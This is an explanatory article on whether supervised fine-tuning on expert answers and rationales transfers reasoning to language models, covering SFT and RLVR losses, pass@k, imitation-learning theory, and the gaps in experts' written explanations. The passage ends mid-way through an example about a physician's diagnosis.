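# Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers and rationales: can imitation transfer expert reasoning to language models?

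## Background: fine-tuning on expert answers and what "transfer" would mean

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adapts a language model after its main training. Developers collect questions with good answers, often from experts, and adjust the model to make it more likely to produce those answers. Many of the answers come with a rationale, the written reasons behind them, which developers hope will teach the model some of the expert's thinking as well as the expert's conclusions. Researchers disagree about how far it does, partly because "it learned to reason like the expert" can mean several things, and a higher test score is consistent with most of them.

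### From raw text to answers

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. In pretraining, developers run the model over trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code. After each batch, they adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. The result is a base model, which contains a lot of information but is bad at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", since a series of quiz questions is a likely piece of text. After fine-tuning on questions with answers, the model outputs that the capital is Paris, a fact it presumably learned in pretraining.

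Most laboratories keep the details of this process private, but the Allen Institute for AI has published them in full for one family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on text richer in mathematics, code and worked reasoning, then a stage for long documents. Post-training follows, with SFT, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. For the larger model, everything up to the base model took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 GPUs, and post-training took about nine. Fine-tuning isn't always such a small part of training, though. Zyphra's *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) lists 660 billion tokens of SFT, more than six times Olmo 3's entire midtraining.

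SFT lowers the same number that pretraining lowers, the loss. Only the text differs, and developers usually leave the question's own tokens out of the sum. For a question $x$ and an expert answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. Training averages this over all the examples. A single term is the penalty for one token: if the model gave the expert's next token a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6. One update adds up the penalties over a small batch of answers and moves each parameter a little in whatever direction lowers the total. The expert's tokens become more probable in their places and the alternatives less so. The push is strongest where the expert's token had a low probability.

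The sum has no term for correctness. If the model gives high probability to a different but equally good proof, the update lowers that probability just as it would for a bad proof. Every token also has equal weight, so when a 300-token rationale comes before a three-token answer, 99 percent of the terms concern the wording of the rationale. During training, the model predicts each token from the expert's earlier tokens, but in use it must predict from its own. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes SFT as a close relative of behavioural cloning, in which a system learns to act by copying a demonstrator's recorded actions.

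The main alternative takes away the expert's text and puts a check in its place. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model samples its own answers and an automatic verifier marks each one. Training then maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

where the reward $r$ is 1 if the verifier accepts answer $y$ and 0 otherwise. Lambert's illustration is the sum of all primes below 20: a short program pulls the final number out of the response and compares it with 77. Updates make successful answers more probable and unsuccessful ones less so. (GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this, scores each answer against the others sampled for the same question.) How the model got to 77 is its own affair.

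In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the thing that acts, here the model. Training is on-policy when its text comes from the model being trained, and off-policy when the text comes from anywhere else, such as a human expert or a stronger model. This distinction doesn't quite match the one between RLVR and SFT, because SFT can also use the model's own text. In rejection sampling, developers sample many answers from a model, keep those that pass a check, and train the model on them with the ordinary SFT loss. If the model never reaches a correct answer to a hard problem in on-policy training, every reward is zero and it learns nothing from that problem. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) starts from the premise that the problems a model could learn most from are the ones that give RLVR no signal, and that an expert's solution may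 be the only usable text about them.

### One problem, three possible targets

Take a small problem. How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both? A developer who wants to fine-tune on it could use any of these as the target:

- The bare answer: "41."
- A concise expert solution: "By inclusion–exclusion, 33 + 20 − 2·6 = 41."
- A long reasoning trace: "Multiples of 3 up to 100: there are 33. Multiples of 5: 20. That's 53, but the multiples of 15 are in both lists, and there are 6 of those, so 53 − 6 = 47. Let me test this on 1 to 15. The numbers that qualify are 3, 5, 6, 9, 10 and 12, so six. My method gives 5 + 3 − 1 = 7. Wrong. Subtracting the overlap once still leaves 15 in the count, and the question rules it out. So subtract it twice: 5 + 3 − 2 = 6, which matches. For 1 to 100, 53 − 12 = 41."

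With the bare answer, the model has to do all the work internally before it outputs a token or two, and the target doesn't show how. The expert solution is correct and rather elegant, but it leaves out the only hard part of the problem, which is where 33, 20 and 6 came from and why the 6 is doubled. Mendes and colleagues describe such solutions as didactic, with gaps that a human reader can fill, marked by phrases like "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain", and no backtracking or self-correction. An expert may well have made the 47 slip on scrap paper, but datasets rarely include that work.

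Text like the long trace above comes mostly from models trained with reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, prints a sample in which the model squares both sides of an equation, works through some algebra, breaks off with "Wait, wait", and goes back to the first squaring. Because the long trace above includes a mistake, SFT on it raises the probability of writing "53 − 6 = 47" as well as the probability of catching the error. If the wrong line were removed, the trace would no longer show an error being caught.

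### What might transfer, and how anyone could tell

Format and style are the easiest things to transfer. They include layout, tone, length, and the habit of writing out steps and then putting the answer where the reader expects it. Testing the model on new problems of the same kind will show whether it has learned them. Its score will also rise, but that may not mean anything else has transferred, because format alone can raise a score. For example, a verifier that checks only for a final number in a box will fail a correct answer written outside it, and a few examples are enough to teach the model to use the box.

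Fine-tuning on expert answers may also teach the model facts it had never absorbed, such as a theorem, a drug interaction or a rule of procedure. Researchers can test for this directly by asking for the fact in different words, or indirectly by asking questions on another subject. A gain that came from facts about contract law, for example, should disappear on questions about chemistry.

Reasoning procedures should transfer from one field to another. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) divide these procedures into four observable habits: verification (checking intermediate results), backtracking (dropping an approach that fails), setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working from the desired result towards the starting point). None of these is specific to one field, so Mendes and colleagues, who trained on competition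 mathematics, also test on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

Changing the rules is a harder test, which a model fails if it has only memorized a procedure. Suppose numbers divisible by both 3 and 5 now count twice in the counting problem. The answer becomes 33 + 20 = 53. A model that has only memorized "subtract the overlap twice" will still answer 41, though its explanation will read like an expert's.

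Judgement is the hardest to pin down. It includes knowing which consideration matters most, when the usual method doesn't apply, and when an answer is good enough to stop. Difficult diagnoses and moral dilemmas depend almost entirely on judgement, unlike the counting problem, which needs almost none. Testing for it requires cases that the expert never saw and that resemble none of the examples, as well as a competent person to mark the results, since no short program can. It is also hard to be sure that a case is new to a model pretrained on trillions of tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide to post-training, is pessimistic: "Imitation copies the answer key. It does not learn to grade." This view comes from engineering experience, and the guide's reason for it is that a demonstration shows the path an expert took but not why that path was good.

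### Counting successes with pass@k

A single accuracy figure hides a distinction that much of the dispute turns on. A model may fail a problem because the solution is out of its reach, or because it finds the solution only one time in ten. The measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, separates the two. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

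and a test score is the average of this over the problems. With $p = 0.1$, pass@1 is 10 percent and pass@10 is already 65 percent. (In practice researchers draw a larger batch of $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out how often a random $k$ of them would include a success. One success in ten draws gives a pass@5 of one half.)

Suppose a base model solves each of two test problems with probability 0.1, and after further training it solves one with probability 0.9 and never solves the other. Its pass@1 rises from 10 to 45 percent, but its pass@32 falls from 97 to 50 percent. Because reliability and coverage can move in opposite directions like this, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends publishing the whole curve, from one attempt to 256.

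High values of $k$ need careful interpretation because more attempts give more chances to guess correctly. Random guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options gives a pass@16 of 99 percent. Answers to mathematics problems are harder to guess, but flawed reasoning can still produce the right answer. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, checked the reasoning by hand for the 25 school-level problems that their base model solved less than 5 percent of the time. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer came from valid reasoning, so the model's success on those problems was not only luck.

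### The rival answers

Some researchers hold that imitation copies only the surface of expert answers. If they are right, gains should collapse when the rules of a task change. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that human solutions are often terse and unlike anything the model would produce, so raising their probability can lead to superficial imitation or memorisation. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on ten examples with corrupted content still improved reasoning considerably, which suggests that the content was not the main source of the gains. But the survey also cites work in which models trained on step-by-step solutions combined simple skills to solve unfamiliar kinds of problems.

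A more favorable reading of the same small datasets is that fine-tuning brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining. *LIMA* (2023), which tuned a model on 1,000 examples, called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes a strong version of the claim: 1,000 examples brought a model level with OpenAI's o1-preview on reasoning, perhaps because they only taught it to write out an ability it already had. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) try to make the idea measurable by looking for the shortest program that reaches a given score using the model's weights. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes is enough for a strong score. But getting the best score from a base model typically took megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training cut that by several orders of magnitude,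 so even on this account post-training contributes a lot. Lambert is sympathetic to the general idea but thinks *LIMA* drew the wrong lesson from it. He expects the hypothesis to hold for light fine-tuning and to fail for frontier models, where post-training takes a growing share of the compute.

Others say that SFT does teach procedure if the text contains some. Gandhi and colleagues compared two small models at Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to hit a target. After identical reinforcement learning, Alibaba's Qwen reached about 60 percent and Meta's Llama about 30. When they first fine-tuned Llama on traces full of checking and backtracking, it caught up with Qwen, even when every solution in the traces was wrong. Traces with placeholder tokens in place of reasoning left it at 30 to 35 percent. All these scores were measured after reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows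 that fine-tuning can teach habits that reinforcement learning builds on, but not that fine-tuning alone produces a good reasoner.

The remaining position is that only practice with feedback builds reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that human examples limit performance. Its evidence is R1-Zero, a model trained without SFT, whose pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent with reinforcement learning. But in comparisons by Yue and colleagues, the base model overtakes its RLVR-trained version once both get enough attempts (by about 9 points at 128 attempts on one benchmark). This suggests that practice had mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Distillation, which is SFT on a stronger model's outputs, did widen the range of problems that a model could solve.

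It is getting harder to tell whether fine-tuning teaches a model to reason or brings out reasoning it already learned, because base models are now trained on reasoning traces before fine-tuning. In ZAYA1-8B, long traces make up 86 percent of one midtraining stage, before SFT begins. If a thousand expert examples then bring out skilled reasoning, the elicitation view attributes the skill to pretraining. But pretraining is also next-token imitation, so imitation may still have taught the model to reason, only earlier and from far more text than any panel of experts could write.

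## What the mathematics of imitation learning proves

Theorists studied imitation, mostly for robots and self-driving cars, years before anyone fine-tuned a chatbot. Their results also apply to text because a model writes an answer in a long series of steps, each depending on the ones before. They proved that, under conditions that are easy to overlook, errors can grow with the square of the answer's length and an imitator can't outperform the expert it copies. Readers who miss those conditions could conclude that imitation can't transfer expertise.

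### How small errors compound

Suppose that at any point in an expert's solution, a model picks a different next step from the expert only one time in a thousand. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one departure is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63 percent. If the error rate stayed the same throughout, the expected number of departures would be just one. But after the first departure, the model has to continue from a text unlike those it trained on, and its error rate there could be anything.

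Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned this worry into a theorem. Let $\epsilon$ be the model's error rate per step along the expert's own path, $T$ the number of steps, and $J$ the expected total cost, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

$$J(\text{model}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon$$

The theorem holds because the model has a chance of about $\epsilon$ of leaving the expert's path at each of the $T$ steps, and in the worst case it gets all the remaining steps, at most $T$, wrong. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the theorem guarantees nothing, because it allows up to 1,000 more mistakes than the expert makes, which is a mistake at every step.

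The bound overcounts somewhat, because the first error rarely comes at the first step. If errors are independent and each one makes every later step wrong, the model gets about 5 steps wrong in a 100-step solution, 19 in a 200-step solution and 368 in a 1,000-step solution. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes a formula for a milder case, in which an error flips all later outputs until another error flips them back. That formula gives about 284 mistakes in 1,000 steps.

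Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), first trains the learner on the expert's demonstrations. The learner then acts on its own, and the expert records what they would have done in each situation it reaches. These corrections are added to the dataset, the learner retrains on all of it, and the cycle repeats. The extra cost is then roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong step can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within five steps, the same error rate gives an extra cost of about 5 instead of 1,000. If some mistakes are irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than for plain imitation.

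For written solutions, an expert would have to read thousands of half-finished and partly wrong attempts and supply the next step for each. On-policy distillation, a descendant of DAgger, gives this job to a stronger model. It's also not obvious that a language model can recover from a mistake at all, because it can't delete what it has written. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and concludes that the usual argument for interactive training doesn't apply unless the model can backtrack in some way. In a reasoning trace, a model can do this by writing "Wait" and correcting itself. Fine-tuning on such traces covers some situations that never arise in a clean expert solution, though the mistakes in them are the teacher's and not the student's.

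### When length stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the penalty for length disappears if the learner minimises the log loss, which is the ordinary SFT loss. Let $J$ now stand for expected reward, so that higher is better. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$

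$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{model}) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $R$ is the maximum total reward (1 if only the final answer earns a mark), $n$ is the number of demonstrations, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner could end up with. Solution length doesn't appear in the formula, so with a million candidate policies and $\delta = 0.05$, about 14,000 demonstrations bring the shortfall down to one percentage point whether solutions take 10 steps or 10,000.

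The proof works with whole solutions instead of single steps. The model and the expert have written the same text up to the first point where they differ. So the chance that they differ somewhere is the same whether the expert or the model writes the solution, and it is not increased by the unfamiliar text the model meets after they differ. The model can lose at most $R$ when it departs from the expert's solution. The log loss keeps departures rare because the log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole text. This does not contradict the older theorem, because Ross and Bagnell took a per-step error rate as given and worked out the worst that could follow, while Foster and colleagues worked out how likely a model is to depart at all after training on $n$ complete demonstrations.

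Their result requires that the expert's policy be among the candidates (realizability), that the model use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, and that the total reward stay bounded as solutions get longer. If the expert is unpredictable, as human writers usually are, the shortfall shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many demonstrations instead of ten. Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues also proved that no interactive method, including DAgger, can beat plain imitation in every case.

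DAgger can still do better in particular cases. In one constructed example, the expert's first move is complicated and random, but a simple second move can make up for getting it wrong. A model that learns only from demonstrations has to learn the complicated move, and the number of demonstrations it needs grows with the complexity. DAgger can learn just the simple correction from a few episodes. Expert prose may be somewhat similar, since its wording is intricate and mostly irrelevant, but SFT has to fit all of it.

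Foster and colleagues also ran experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. Stretching the task from 50 to 500 steps barely changed how far the imitator fell short of the expert, and in the game the shortfall even shrank. But when a small language model had to close a series of brackets in the right order, the shortfall grew with length. They attribute this to longer bracket sequences needing a more complex expert, and the size of the expert network's weights did grow with length. Long mathematical problems probably resemble the brackets more than the walking robot, because they tend to be harder as well as longer.

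### Why showing the steps can make a task learnable

Extra steps can also make learning much easier. Take a string of 20 bits, and let the answer be 1 if an odd number of certain bits are on and 0 otherwise. The learner has to find out which bits count, and there are $2^{20}$ possible subsets, about a million. A guess that is wrong about a single bit agrees with the true answer on exactly half of all inputs, and so does a guess that is wrong about ten. Neural networks learn by small adjustments, which only works if some wrong guesses are better than others, and here they are all equally bad. (Someone who knew that the rule had this form could find the subset with linear algebra from a few dozen examples. So the answers do contain the information, but a network has no good way to search for it.)

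Now suppose each example also shows a running total, 1 for odd and 0 for even, after every bit. Say the first four bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and the running totals are 1, 1, 1, 0. The first bit counts, because the total went from 0 to 1. The third doesn't, because it was on and the total stayed where it was. The fourth counts. The second was off, so another example will have to settle it. The learner now has 20 separate yes-or-no questions instead of one question with a million possible answers, and ten random examples settle all of them about 98 percent of the time. (The running totals do bring back compounding errors, since one slip flips all the later totals.)

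Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, proved a similar result more generally. In their setting, one fixed rule produces each new token from the text so far. It runs $T$ times, and the last token is the answer. They compared a learner that sees only questions and answers with one that sees the whole chain, and tested both on the final answer alone. The number of examples needed depends on how flexible the family of candidate rules is. They measured this by its VC dimension $D$, the largest number of inputs to which the rules can assign every possible pattern of yes and no. A number of examples proportional to $T \cdot D$ is enough to learn from answers alone, and some families require that many. With the chain, a number proportional to $D \log T$ is enough. For chains of 1,000 steps, these numbers are 1,000$D$ and about 10$D$, ignoring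 constants.

The reason is that a full chain splits into $T$ ordinary examples of the form "after this text comes this token". Without the chain, the learner has to allow for every sequence of hidden steps that might have led to the answer, and the number of such sequences can double with every step.

The difference in computing time is even larger. Joshi and colleagues looked at rules in which each new bit is a weighted vote of the last $d$ bits. Linear programming, a standard method, can find suitable weights from the chain in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. No algorithm can do this in polynomial time from the answers alone, assuming that certain simple circuits are hard to learn. That assumption is unproven, but it follows from others that cryptography relies on.

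This theorem is the best theoretical argument for training on rationales, but it applies only when the rationale is the computation that produced the answer and each step follows from the text so far by the same learnable rule. It doesn't cover solutions that leave steps out, as experts' written solutions often do, or justifications written after the fact, which may not describe how the expert reached the answer.

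### SFT as a strange kind of reinforcement learning

How narrowly the SFT loss defines success becomes clearer if one rewrites its gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters, as an average over answers that the model itself might sample. For a question $x$ with expert answer $y^*$,

$$-\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x) = -\sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

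The indicator $\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]$ is 1 for the expert's exact text and 0 for anything else, so only one term of the sum is nonzero, and in that term the two probabilities cancel. In reinforcement learning, the corresponding gradient is the average of $r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$. So SFT amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for reproducing the expert's text word for word and 0 for every other answer, including other correct ones. The reward is also multiplied by one over the text's probability under the model.

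That multiplier can be enormous. If a model gives each token of a 300-token solution a probability of one half, the whole text has a probability of about $5 \times 10^{-91}$. A model that had to sample this text to earn the reward would, in practice, never earn it. SFT avoids this problem by supplying the text and multiplying the reward by the inverse of the text's probability, about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

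Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, blame the multiplier for SFT's tendency to memorise. They argue that it makes training unstable and focuses it on the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. Their fix, dynamic fine-tuning, multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token. They trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and averaged each model's scores on five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average rose from 15.9 percent to 18.0 with SFT and to 31.6 with dynamic fine-tuning. SFT sometimes lowered scores on hard problems. On the 2024 AIME, the 7B version fell from 6.7 to 2.5 percent with SFT but rose to 8.6 with dynamic fine-tuning.

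The multiplier makes SFT's updates look larger than they are. A model computes its probabilities from a raw score for each possible token. SFT raises the score of the expert's token with a push of $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so the push is never greater than 1. Dynamic fine-tuning changes the push to $p(1-p)$. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the push falls from 0.5 to 0.25, but for a token at 0.01 it falls from 0.99 to about 0.01. Dynamic fine-tuning therefore works largely by ignoring tokens the model gives a low probability. This helps when those tokens are only quirks of phrasing, but if they contain the one insight the model was missing, the method discards most of what the expert had to offer.

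*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the same weakness in reinforcement learning that bases its reward on the probability of the reference answer. The scores that Wu and colleagues report are also what one would expect if dynamic fine-tuning mostly strengthens abilities a model already has. The three models already specialised in mathematics scored 8 to 14 points higher with dynamic fine-tuning than with SFT, while the two general-purpose Llama models scored only 1 to 5 points higher.

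### When checking is easier than writing

If SFT is a form of reinforcement learning, it's not obvious why real reinforcement learning should work better. This is especially puzzling when the reward comes from a model trained on the same data. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use it to score the language model's own attempts. The reward model can't contain any information that wasn't in the choices, and sampling from the language model adds none. Swamy and colleagues proved that if the reward models and policies are equally expressive and the optimisation is perfect, this two-stage method gives the same result as training the language model on the choices directly.

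In their experiments it didn't. They trained models to summarise posts, using the same data, starting model and optimiser for both methods, and the models that practised on their own attempts had a clearly higher win rate. The gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as they varied the amount of data. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, so more practice did not explain the gap.

The explanation they favour is a generation-verification gap, meaning good answers are easier to recognise than to write. In a maze, checking a route only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but finding a route from anywhere requires knowing which way to turn in every cell. If the check is simpler, a model should need fewer examples to learn it. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that do well on some simple check, while direct imitation has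 to search among all policies.

If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear without the gap. Swamy and colleagues removed the gap in two ways. First, they cut the summaries to two words, so that writing one was hardly more difficult than judging it. Second, they used full summaries but scored them by word overlap with a particular human-written summary. A judge would then need to know that summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Practice improved scores by about one point at most with two-word summaries and not at all with the overlap score.

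The experiments concern preferences between summaries, and Swamy and colleagues extend the argument to SFT on expert answers by analogy. (RLVR is less puzzling because its verifier adds information from outside.) If the analogy holds, reinforcement learning should help most where a good answer is easy to recognise, as with a proof or a program that has tests, and less where recognising good judgement takes nearly as much judgement as exercising it.

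### Whether an imitator can beat its teachers

The claim that an imitator can't outperform its teacher is true in a precise sense. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, considered a model that learns from several experts and matches their combined answers perfectly. Sampling from it is like picking one of the experts at random for each question, so its expected score is the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

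But nobody has to sample that way. Language models have a setting called temperature, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the model samples. At temperature 1 it uses them unchanged, and close to 0 it nearly always gives the most probable answer. Suppose three experts answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. At temperature 1, a perfect imitator is also right 70 percent of the time. At a temperature near 0 it gives the majority's answer, which is right with probability

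$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

So the imitator is right 78 percent of the time, more often than any of its teachers. This improvement depends on the experts making their mistakes independently. If all three had learned the same mistakes from the same textbook, the majority would be right 70 percent of the time, like each of them. Even with a single teacher, the imitator can be right every time if the teacher's mistakes are random slips, because the right answer is then still the most common one for every question.

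Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on the written moves of online chess games, leaving out players above a certain rating. At a temperature near 0, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The improvement came mostly from large gains in a small number of positions, which fits the idea that the vote cancels out individual blunders. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the stronger players' moves were less varied, so there were fewer individual errors to cancel. They add that the effect only removes errors and isn't evidence of new abstract reasoning. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call it skill denoising and distinguish it from skill selection and skill generalization. Only skill generalization would take a model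 beyond what some expert could already do.

It's unclear how well the vote works for long rationales. Three experts may prove the same theorem in three different ways, so no proof has a majority even though all three agree on the conclusion. Part of dynamic fine-tuning's success may also come from an effect similar to lowering the temperature. The method concentrates probability on tokens that were already likely, and Wu and colleagues compared their models at temperature 1, where a model with flatter probabilities is more likely to make mistakes by sampling unlikely tokens.

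### What the theorems assume

Realizability is doubtful for language models. An expert who looked at a scan or remembers a similar case has used information that isn't in the question, and a policy that sees only the question can't use it. If the model's best imitation is off by a fixed amount at each step, the penalty for length can come back. Foster and colleagues found that log loss still avoids this penalty under a stricter measure, which compares the model with the expert over whole solutions, but matching the expert well over a whole solution is much harder than doing so at each step.

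The bounds are also nearly uninformative for models of realistic size. A model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so the formula of Foster and colleagues requires about 90 billion demonstrations before its guarantee rules out anything. Yet fine-tuning on a thousand examples has visible effects, presumably because pretraining has already narrowed the possibilities enormously. None of these theorems describes that starting point, which is what the dispute over elicitation is about.

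The analyses also define error differently. In the compounding argument, every departure from the expert is an error, but an expert who wrote the same solution twice would choose different words far more often than once in a thousand tokens, and nearly all of those differences would be harmless. Joshi and colleagues grade only the final answer. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) uses their framework with a much stricter criterion, under which a single wrong token anywhere in the chain counts as failure, so even a model that found a better proof than the expert's would fail.

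The most serious limitation for transfer is that these guarantees apply only to new questions of the same kind as the training questions. Zhang and colleagues list this assumption among the limits of their theory and note that extending the theory to reasoning would mean dropping it. The theorems don't cover out-of-distribution tests, such as a new subject or a changed rule. A model could meet every guarantee on the counting problem with 3 and 5 and still answer 41 after the rule changes.

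## What an expert's written reasoning leaves out

The theorem of Joshi and colleagues assumes that a rationale is the computation that produced the answer, which is doubtful when a person wrote the rationale. People are poor at reporting what caused their own choices, and experts leave out steps that practice has made automatic. Even a candid expert may have relied on something missing from the written case, such as how the patient looked.

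### Explaining a choice afterwards

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which interviewers in a shop showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it. In another experiment in the paper, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later answered questions such as one asking them to name a detergent. Learning the pairs doubled the rate of matching answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers with reasons like "My mother uses Tide."

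Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly cause them, not by remembering how they decided. These explanations are right when the real cause happens to be obvious. The experiments are a poor guide to how often people's explanations are wrong in general, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations where they expected mistakes. A mathematician who misremembers how she found a proof can still write down a valid one, and a model can learn from it. False explanations are a bigger problem for judgements, because a reader may have only the stated reasons to assess them by.

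Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that such experiments ask people for information they never paid attention to, so they have to guess. In their model, people can report whatever is in short-term memory at the time. Someone who thinks aloud while working only has to put that into words, but someone who explains a decision later has to retrieve what they still remember and infer the rest.

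They also reexamined an old experiment that Nisbett and Wilson had used as evidence. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he set one cord swinging as if by accident, and they typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third credited the hint, but the people who didn't mention it had all described the solution as coming to them in a single step. In another study, people who thought aloud while solving block puzzles sometimes reported a sudden insight, but the transcripts always showed the steps that led up to it.

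Thinking aloud also leaves gaps, and the gaps are probably largest for experts. People tend to fall silent when a problem gets hard, and with enough practice, the steps stop passing through short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which makes it run about ten times faster but leaves fewer intermediate results to inspect. Chess grandmasters who thought aloud tended not to mention what had led them straight to a move. Most expert rationales are explanations that the expert wrote afterwards and tidied up for a reader, not records of thinking aloud. Published olympiad solutions skip steps for the same reason.

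### Counting the missing steps

In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck, and compared what the surgeons said with a master list of 46 steps. On average, the surgeons left out 14 of the 27 actions, 10 of the 14 items of clinical knowledge and 3.6 of the 5 decisions. They explained how to carry out an action only 13 percent of the time. They left out a larger share of the decisions than of the actions or knowledge, which is a problem for a developer who buys expert rationales to teach a model judgement.

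Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview methods that recover this material. The interviewer goes through the procedure with the expert and asks, at each decision, what the alternatives are and what would make the expert choose one over another. This prompting raised the number of steps surgeons described from 20 to 31 of the 46, so about a third were still missing. For another procedure, inserting a shunt into the femoral artery, *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* found that the interviews produced descriptions about 70 percent more complete than those from unaided recall.

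The recovered steps seem to help learners. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, randomly assigned 26 trainees to the usual course on cricothyrotomy or to one rebuilt from interviews with six surgeons. When the trainees performed the operation on a dummy, those from the rebuilt course scored 17.75 out of 19 and the others 15.14. Their scores on a written test did not differ significantly. (The rebuilt course also had a different teacher, who had taken part in the interviews, so the steps may not deserve all the credit.)

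AI researchers ran into the same problem decades ago. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s were programs made of hand-written if–then rules. MYCIN, for example, recommended treatments for bacterial infections. To get the rules, engineers interviewed specialists, who could solve cases easily but struggled to say what rules they followed. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the founders of the field, called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Interviewing experts later got easier. Commoncog's *An Easier Method for Extracting Tacit Knowledge* describes a toolkit from 1998 that graduate students could learn and use with fire commanders and naval electronic warfare specialists. Fine-tuning doesn't require anyone to state rules, but if the training examples are the experts' own write-ups, they still leave out whatever the experts couldn't put into words.

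### The physician who saw the patient

Even a physician who could report every step of her thinking might have relied on information that is missing from the written case. Suppose the case describes a 58-year-old man with chest pain and a normal heart tracing. Half of the patients who fit this description look grey and sweaty, and the physician admits exactly those. Of the patients who look ill, 80 percent are having a heart attack, compared with 10 percent of the others. The records contain only the description, the decision and the outcome.

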